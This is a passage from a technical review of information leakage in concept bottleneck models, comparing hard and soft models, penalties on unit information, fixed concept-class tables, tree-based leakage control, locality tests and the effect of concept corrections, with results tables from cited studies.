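Parisini and colleagues state that hard models have no leakage "by definition", because the concept predictor learns without the task labels and the label predictor receives only binary values. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude instead that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the concepts take.

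Thresholded predictions can carry extra information through their mistakes. Suppose a set of digits has no 4s, half the digits are odd, and the concept predictor mistakes a tenth of the odd digits (all of them 9s) for 4s. The concept label for "4" is always 0, so it carries no information about parity, but when the thresholded prediction is 1, the digit is odd. A label predictor that has learned this predicts parity correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%, and the leakage is about 0.05 bits.

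With many concepts, the thresholded predictions can carry much more extra information. Once the concept labels are known, these predictions can add at most the information in the pattern of errors. For a concept predicted wrongly in 3.4% of images, this limit is 0.21 bits. For 112 such concepts, the total could reach 24 bits, three times the amount needed to identify one of 200 species. To bring the limit below one bit, the concept predictor would have to make no more than about one error per 1,300 predictions.

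The errors in thresholded concept predictions carry some extra information in some cases and almost none in others. In the parity experiment of *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, thresholding returned accuracy to chance, and so did averaging thresholded votes from Monte Carlo dropout. But on CUB's per-image labels, the thresholded predictions of Saralajew and colleagues' joint model identified far more species than the true labels did.

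However, a label predictor can normally use informative errors only if it trains on predictions that contain them. In the digit example, no training image has a true label marking "is 4" as present, so a predictor trained only on true labels has no basis for connecting the concept with odd digits. Parisini and colleagues call a model "hard" only if its label predictor learns from true labels, and that training procedure accounts for much of the effect they attribute to the definition.

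Even then, a hard model's predictions can carry more information about the task than the labels do. In the earlier example with 20% of the labels flipped at random, the thresholded predictions are always right. A label predictor trained on the flipped labels still learns that "present" usually means y = 1, so it reaches 100% accuracy when given the predictions and 80% when given the labels. This hard model scores 0.72 on Parisini and colleagues' measure, CTL, because its prediction carries 1 bit about the task and the label carries 0.278. Their definition doesn't exclude this extra information, even though it is harmless.

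Mahinpei and colleagues base their conclusion on an experiment with random hyperplanes, in which many meaningless yes-or-no facts about an image together located it well enough to classify it fairly accurately. But the label predictor received the true concept values, so prediction errors could not have carried the extra information.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage differently, as I(y; x | c) being above zero. This quantity depends on the data and the concept list, so changing the scores cannot remove the leakage.

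| Meaning of "leakage" | True values of random concepts | Thresholded predictions with informative errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions add task information to the labels, I(y; ĉ &#124; c) > 0 | No | Yes |
| A prediction carries more task information than its own label (Parisini and colleagues) | No | Possible, though they rule it out |
| Concepts carry more about the data than people intend (Mahinpei and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
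| The input adds task information to the labels (*Foundations of Interpretable Models*) | Yes, if the list is incomplete | Yes, if the list is incomplete |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. The rest is about prediction errors, where the claim that hard models cannot leak is too strong.

### Penalising what a unit reveals about the input

Thresholding discards information after the network has computed its scores. Almudévar and colleagues instead try to keep that information out of the scores. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model penalises I(z_j; x | c_j), the information that z_j, the unit for concept j, carries about the input x beyond the concept's label c_j.

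The penalty works by making each unit predictable from its label. The model adds random noise to every unit, so each input gives a distribution p(z_j | x) instead of a single value. A second distribution, q(z_j | c_j), depends only on the label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two are, and its average over the data is an upper limit on the information:

I(z_j; x | c_j) ≤ average of KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)).

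The full training loss is

L_Y + β L_C + γ Σ_j KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)),

where β weights the concept loss and γ the new penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, q is a normal distribution centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, which reduces the divergence to half the squared distance between the unit's average value and its target.

Suppose the unit for "black wings" averages 3.5 for one black-winged species and 2.5 for another. The penalty is ½ · 0.5² = 0.125 nats, and because of the noise, a label predictor could tell the two species apart from this unit only 69% of the time. The ordinary concept loss would barely differ between the two values. A larger gap would make the species easier to tell apart, but the penalty would grow with the square of the gap.

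In theory, the information that the units leak can't exceed the total divergence, so when γ is at least 1, a hidden code adds at least as much to the loss as it removes. In experiments, however, some models trained at γ = 1 still solved tasks that their concepts don't determine. This is probably because the software gives the penalty less weight than the formula does, for example by averaging it over the units.

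Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, withholding part of the concept information. They measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about the withheld features once the concept labels were known. Each cell gives the task accuracy, then this reduction.

| Dataset | Standard | Hard, autoregressive | Minimal, low γ | Minimal, medium γ | Minimal, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
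| MPI3D, pictures of objects | 99.9% / 28.1% | 24.2% / 28.2% | 92.7% / 10.7% | 46.0% / 6.7% | 24.9% / 0.0% |
| 3dshapes | 100% / 18.1% | 29.7% / 18.4% | 100% / 2.5% | 32.2% / 0.2% | 30.1% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% / 18.5% | 68.9% / 18.2% | 72.4% / 18.0% | 70.8% / 18.1% | 70.5% / 17.6% |
| CUB | 77.6% / 3.8% | 75.5% / 3.9% | 78.3% / 3.4% | 77.4% / 2.8% | 73.5% / 2.4% |
| AwA2, photographs of animals | 91.1% / 1.4% | 89.9% / 1.6% | 90.6% / 1.0% | 90.1% / 0.9% | 88.7% / 0.7% |

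On the two synthetic image datasets, a high γ removed all the measurable extra information, and accuracy fell to about the level of the hard model. This drop is expected when the concepts provide little information about the task. The autoregressive model's units contain as much extra information as the standard model's, but its accuracy is low because thresholding keeps that information from the label predictor.

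The measure can also miss leakage. On 3dshapes, the task is to name an object's shape, and the withheld features are the colours of the floor and walls. With a low γ, the units revealed little about these colours, yet the model still named every shape correctly. Since the concept labels allow only about 30% accuracy, the units must have kept nearly all of the leaked information about shape.

On the photographs, the penalty removed much less. The reduction on CIFAR-10 barely changed, and the differences on CUB are close to the margins of about one point. One reason may be that photographs often leave a concept uncertain. If the exact probability of a concept is p, the average squared distance to the targets is smallest at 3(2p − 1), which is 0.6 for p = 0.6 and 2.4 for p = 0.9. The unit therefore remains a graded score that can still reveal whether a photograph is dark or a branch hides the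 belly. Average concept accuracy on the photographs fell by at most half a point.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise everything that the concepts reveal about the input. One version of their loss is, apart from a constant,

L_Y + L_C + β I(x; ĉ),

where an estimator supplies the last term and β is its weight. The other version replaces that term with an entropy:

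L_Y + (1 − β)(L_C − H(ĉ)).

At β = 0.5, the value they chose, this halves the weight of the concept loss and rewards less confident predictions.

Both versions are blunter than the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues. The scores depend on the labels only through the input, so

I(x; ĉ) = I(c; ĉ) + I(x; ĉ | c).

The first part is the information the scores carry about the concepts, which the model is supposed to learn. The penalty applies equally to this information and to the extra information, and only the concept loss encourages the model to keep the concept information.

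Despite this, accuracy mostly rose. On CUB, it rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for a soft joint model and from 64.4% to 69.1% for an independently trained hard one. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, the soft joint model went from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. On AwA2, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3.

These gains are hard to attribute to less leakage. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with the impurity scores OIS and NIS, and the soft joint model's OIS on CUB fell from 4.7 to 2.0. But Parisini and colleagues found OIS clearly above zero even for hard models. Galliamov and colleagues also report that ordinary concept bottleneck models compressed the input more than the versions with the penalty, although the penalty should increase compression. Tests with six values of β were inconclusive. The method may therefore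 improve training in some other way.

### Fixed links from concepts to classes

In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) remove the trained label predictor. They ask GPT-4 for five visible parts of each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". A fixed table records which descriptions belong to which class, and a class's score is the sum of the predicted probabilities of its descriptions. Two classes with identical lists always get equal scores, so the model can't separate them through a hidden code in the probabilities, as a model can in the cats and dogs example.

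The model is almost as accurate as a classifier that uses the image features directly, reaching 86.0% on CUB and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 86.4% and 70.1%. But the table doesn't stop the concept predictor from encoding the class. As with VLG-CBM, training labels each image only with descriptions from its own class's list, so a description listed for a single class can become a detector for that class. The label loss encourages this because it also adjusts the concept predictor. The class scores are also sums of graded probabilities, even though the paper's title refers to hard models.

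To test for leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts from trained models and treated a rapid drop in accuracy as a sign of low leakage. Their own model's accuracy dropped fastest, while a model with random concepts still identified about 90% of flowers after losing the most important tenth of its concepts. But a rapid drop could also mean that each class depends on a few concept scores that act as class detectors, so the test doesn't distinguish clean concepts from leaky ones.

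### Confining leakage to part of a decision tree

The method in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps some leakage but limits where it can affect predictions. Its decision tree can use soft scores only to split groups of examples that the true concept labels leave mixed, and each of these splits can use only the score of a concept already used in the same branch.

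When the label predictor was an ordinary decision tree trained on true concept labels, soft scores and thresholded predictions gave identical accuracy on all three of the paper's tasks. Such a tree splits every concept at a value between 0 and 1, so it thresholds the soft scores itself.

| Task | Tree on true labels | Same tree with soft extensions | Tree trained on soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
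| Digits | 47.2% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Birds, 45 concepts | 46.5% | 47.4% | 55.6% |
| Intensive care | 81.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% |

The extensions recovered only about a tenth of the gap on the birds, but they show which predictions depend on leakage. In a smaller example with the digits 6, 8 and 9, the method extended only three of the tree's fifteen branches. In one of those branches, a split on the score for "large length" carried 0.23 bits of leakage and raised accuracy from 45% to 58%. With scores from a joint model, a split in the same branch carried 0.97 bits and raised accuracy to 81%.

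In the bird tree, one branch ends with red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the available concept labels can't separate. The extension separates them by whether the score for "solid breast pattern" is above 70%. The two species have the same label for this concept, so the score may reflect a real difference between their breasts that the majority vote erased, or something else in the photograph, such as the colour of the head. The tree shows where the decision uses that score, and a person can stop before that split and accept that the bird could be either species.

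## Does the extra information make a model less interpretable or harder to correct?

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger of leakage with an imagined model that recommends cancer treatment from a tumour biopsy. Its concepts are features that pathologists routinely record, such as grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that. If the biopsy contains subtle signs of spread, the model can learn to encode this information in the grade score. For example, high-grade tumours might score 0.95 if the cancer has spread and 0.85 if it hasn't.

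Critics of leakage claim that it undermines explanations and corrections and makes models fragile when the data change. A doctor who sees "high grade" in both cases can't tell why the recommendations differ, because the displayed concepts no longer account for the prediction. If the doctor confirms the high grade by entering 1, this erases the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, and the label predictor may respond as if the cancer had spread. And if the apparent signs of spread come from how one hospital stains its samples, the model may fail at another hospital.

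Almudévar and colleagues explain that corrections become ambiguous when a unit contains information about the input beyond its concept. The concept's true value then no longer determines what the unit should be. Many values are compatible with "high grade", and choosing one is partly a guess about the other information in the unit.

### Knee models with a single concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested whether displayed concepts account for predictions. They trained models on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the true value of the same concept. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted arthritis grade.

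| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 1 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With the tenth concept alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 from the true values. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network without a concept loss also had an error of 0.44, so this single score seems to carry about as much information as a network can extract from the X-ray. Someone reading the explanation would see only one feature of the knee, not the other information in the score. Sequential models also had lower errors than the true values gave for nine of the ten concepts, but by at most 0.09, so most of the effect comes from joint training.

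On CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much each concept influenced the species prediction and compared this with the concept's influence in a label predictor that received true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. They conclude that the models use concept scores as proxies for the species. But they don't report how well two label predictors trained on true concepts agree with each other. A species can be identified from the 112 voted labels in many ways, so even models without leakage might weigh the concepts differently.

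### Which part of the image affects a concept score?

An explanation can also mislead if the score for "leg colour" doesn't depend on the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. The maps highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern" and didn't highlight the legs for "leg colour". The same happened with independent training, so the label loss can't be the cause. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

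Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, used a more direct test, blacking out parts of each photograph. A model respects locality if each concept prediction depends only on the region that shows the concept. On CUB, hiding the relevant body part changed a concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The difference was larger on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, where the average change was 0.144 for relevant regions and 0.095 for unrelated ones. In one CUB example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour, presumably because the model inferred it from the head and body.

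Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models as a partial remedy, but their results give little support for this. On CUB, these models' predictions were harder to change, but hiding the relevant part changed them about as much (0.035) as hiding an unrelated part (0.034). On artificial images of squares and triangles, hiding an unrelated shape changed a concept embedding model's predictions by 0.355, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

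Poor locality and leakage are different problems, and each can occur without the other. If a model predicts "black tail" from the head and its score always equals the label, the score contains no information beyond the label. A score could also depend only on the tail and still encode the species through small differences in the tail's shade. Raman and colleagues found that a direct connection from the input to the label predictor, which can reduce leakage in the concept scores, did not improve locality.

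The training labels may matter more. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) made images that each showed three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the pack and the type of poker hand as the task label. When the images included many combinations of cards, 70–80% of the positive influence on most concept scores came from the correct card. Without a concept loss, the figure was 30–40%, about what it would be if all three cards had equal influence.

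Furby and colleagues then used the same three cards for every hand of a given type. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so a model could predict all three by detecting any one of them. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most scores no longer depended mainly on the correct card. CUB's voted labels have the same weakness, since every bird of a species has identical labels. The poor locality on CUB may therefore come from its labels more than from the design of concept bottleneck models. But labelling images individually doesn't guarantee good locality. On chest X-rays, less than 40% of the positive influence came from the areas that radiologists had outlined.

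### Corrections that erase information

Replacing a soft model's concept scores with the true values can make it less accurate if it has learned to use its own scores, as Havasi and colleagues found on hospital records and birds. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports an extreme case on artificial images of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes. At λ = 0.01, joint models classified 99.6% of images correctly from their own scores but only 23.3% from the true concept labels, which is close to chance. At λ = 1, both figures were 100%.

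At the lower λ, however, thresholded concept predictions matched the labels only 51.6% of the time, so anyone who checked them would have noticed a problem. The 3dshapes model that lost 67 points when Parisini and colleagues corrected its concepts is more worrying because its concept accuracy was perfect.

Concept embedding models can avoid this loss, because their vectors still carry other information about the image after a correction. But Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that this extra information becomes a drawback on unfamiliar inputs. They added random noise to test images and then corrected every concept. An ordinary concept bottleneck model became as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its label predictor received the same zeros and ones in both cases. A concept embedding model remained clearly less accurate on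 the noisy images, because the noise still affected its vectors.

They call this leakage poisoning and propose a minimum standard for corrections. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate, on any kind of input, as the best possible classifier that uses only the corrected concepts.

Their MixCEM model tries to meet this standard by discarding the extra information when an input looks unfamiliar. It learns one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent", and adds a vector r(x) that depends on the image:

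v = v_fixed + (1 − H(p)) · r(x),

where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted concept probability. At p = 0.99, the model keeps about 92% of r(x). At p = 0.6, it keeps only 3%. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. But it relies on concept predictions becoming less certain when the data change, as they did with noisy images. If a new hospital's staining left the predictions confident and wrong, the misleading information would still get through.

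### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on leakage poisoning, accepts that leakage can cause harm but argues that it doesn't have to. A model with an incomplete concept list needs other information to be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore judges leakage by whether this information interferes with the named concepts, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

The definition divides the bottleneck into C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction to concept i replaces, and R, everything that corrections leave alone. The conditions, in slightly simplified notation, are:

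- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The untouched part contains all the information about the task that the concept labels lack.
- Localization: I(y; C̄ᵢ | everything else in the bottleneck) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | the other labels). The replaceable part of a concept contributes as much about the task as the concept's label does.

The four bird species differ in belly colour and beak shape. Suppose every photograph shows both, but only belly colour has a label. If the extra units encode beak shape, they supply the missing bit and the belly unit supplies the other. Both conditions hold, and correcting the belly unit changes the predicted species. If the extra units encode the species itself, they still supply the missing bit, so sufficiency holds. But the belly unit adds no further information, so correcting it might not change the prediction.

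Taken literally, the localization condition also excludes some models whose information is perfectly separated. In the majority-of-three task, the label c₁ adds 0.31 bits of information about y when only c₂ is known, but 0.5 bits when the missing concept is also known. A model with two exact named units and an extra unit for the missing concept would therefore fail the condition, even though correcting its concepts would work as intended.

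To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck after every concept is set to its true value, so the label predictor f must predict the task from the true concepts and any other information that remains after the corrections. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, only the true concepts remain, and the term is the same loss that independent training uses for the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues likewise gave the label predictor true concepts when they trained their side channel.

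With cross-entropy loss and a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest possible value of L_int is the uncertainty that remains about the task:

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c).

The data fix H(y | c), so minimising the loss maximises I(y; R | c), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections work as intended and doesn't show that training will achieve localization. In the bird example, extra units that encode the species give the same minimum loss as extra units that encode only the beak.

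Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to favour the beak, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and the true belly colour is already available. This is plausible, but recognising the species as a whole may be just as easy to learn. Espinosa Zarlenga also experimented on SUN, a dataset with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each. Some versions of the model randomly switched off 75% of the extra units during training, to prevent memorisation of images and make the label predictor rely more on the concepts.

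### Birds with 22 concepts and 500 extra units

The main experiment uses 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and adds 500 units without names or labels. The label predictor is linear, so its weights are easy to compare with those of a separately trained model without the extra units. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five largest weights the two models had in common.

| Measure | 500 extra units, trained with L_int | Independent model |
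|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Shared weights with an independent model, out of five | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The last figure for the independent model compares two training runs with different random starts. Without L_int, the model with extra units shared only 2.01 of its five largest weights with the independent model, and correcting concepts did not improve its accuracy. With L_int, corrections improved its accuracy. After enough of them, it was more accurate than the independent model given all 22 correct concepts, so it was using information that the labels lack.

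The 26-point advantage before any corrections may arise because the extra units compensate for errors in the predicted concepts as well as for missing concepts. With a 22-concept CUB list, Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% accuracy from the true concept labels, so prediction errors probably account for much of the independent model's low score.

L_int also made other leaky models respond to corrections, including joint models that use logits and concept embedding models trained without random interventions. Results were similar on four further datasets or concept lists. The exception was a dataset of animals with only 9 of 85 concepts. There, joint models with ordinary soft scores started out more accurate than independent ones, but their accuracy initially fell as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected concepts. These models can store extra information only in the scores that a correction overwrites.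 Corrections therefore erase useful information when it leaks into the named scores, but a model can avoid this by storing the information elsewhere.

### Can a model respond well to corrections and still explain badly?

Espinosa Zarlenga tests whether a model uses its concepts properly by checking how well it responds to corrections. One of the paper's experiments suggests this test is too easy to pass. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with L_int but no concept loss, and picked 22 ordinary units to stand for the 22 concepts. Correcting these units improved accuracy, although their average AUC for the concepts was only 81%, compared with 94% for the independent model.

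This is possible because L_int trains the label predictor on true values. The predictor can learn what a 1 in the "black wings" unit means when a person enters it, regardless of what the unit measures at other times. A good response to a correction shows that the model can use a fact someone supplies, but not that it relied on that fact for its original prediction, which is what an explanation is supposed to reveal.

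Similarly, concept embedding models can respond well to corrections even when their vectors contain a lot of leaked task information. With alignment leakage, a correction can raise accuracy regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't accept a good response to corrections as evidence that these models have low leakage.

### Do similar weights mean similar reasoning?

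The overlap in weights is better evidence because it concerns the predictions a model makes without help. Unlike Margeloiu and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga reports how closely two independent models agree, which shows that an overlap of 4.31 out of 5 is about as high as can be expected. The result suggests the model with extra units gives each species' most important concepts the same priority as a model without leakage.

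But the five largest weights can account for only a small part of a prediction. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 1 for some species and are each present in half of the birds, while the 500 extra units each have a weight of 0.2 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The five concepts contribute 5 · 0.25 = 1.25 to the variance of the species' total, and the extra units contribute 500 · 0.04 = 20. The extra units then produce 94% of the variation, although none of them is among the five largest weights. Settling the question would require comparing each unit's weight multiplied by its standard deviation.

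Two models can also give equal weight to scores that carry different information. The joint loss still trains the named scores to help predict the species, so the "black wings" score in the leaky model may contain more information than its counterpart in the independent model. A concept AUC of 93.65% doesn't rule this out, because AUC measures only how well the scores separate birds with the concept from birds without it.

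Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez swapped concept predictors and label predictors between five joint models trained on all 112 CUB concepts with λ = 1. Average accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Each label predictor therefore worked with scores from other models, which rules out a code shared by only one concept predictor and its label predictor. But the models started from the same pretrained network and may have learned similar codes, so compatible scores can still contain leaked information.

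### What can a user infer from a partial explanation?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics must define interpretability before anyone can test whether leakage reduces it. Parisini and colleagues define a model as interpretable if one can trace its output, deterministically and uniquely, to how active its meaningful concepts are. One can test this by finding inputs with the same displayed concepts and checking whether the model gives them different labels. The bird model with 500 extra units fails this test whenever it distinguishes two species with the same 22 concepts, which is what the extra units are for.

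Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, and that experts often give partial reasons too. On this view, a leaky model offers the same partial explanation as a clean one and is also more accurate. But this confuses explaining why a label is correct with explaining why the model predicted it. If the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share, a model that uses nothing else must give both animals the same probabilities. Those concepts don't explain what makes an animal a cat, but they show a user everything the prediction depends on, including why it is uncertain. A leaky model may correctly predict "cat" while displaying concepts that apply equally to dogs.

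How much a user can infer also depends on where the extra information is. If it is in separate units and the label predictor is linear, the total for each species splits into a part from the named concepts and a part from the unnamed units. Suppose the concepts add 2 more points to the crow's total than to the raven's, and the extra units add 3 more to the raven's than to the crow's. The model predicts a raven, and a user who sees both parts can tell that the named concepts did not decide the prediction. A user who sees only the concepts would have reason to expect a crow. The split is imperfect, because extra units can also encode named concepts, but when the extra information is inside the "black wings" score, a user can't make even this comparison.

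For some tasks, a partial explanation is enough. Someone sorting wildlife photographs may want the most accurate species predictions, a few visible features to check and a way to correct obvious mistakes. A model with separate extra units and training on true concepts suits this purpose, as long as new photographs resemble the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga's preference for the more accurate model is reasonable here, and the paper cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability.

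The imagined cancer model is different, because the doctor has to judge whether the recommendation follows from the patient's condition. An unnamed contribution might reflect the spread of the cancer or the hospital's staining method, and the doctor can't tell from average accuracy which one affected this patient. Before such a model is built, Parisini and colleagues recommend testing increasingly flexible label predictors on true concept labels to see how accurately they can perform the task. If none is accurate enough and no further concept labels are available, they conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model with those data.
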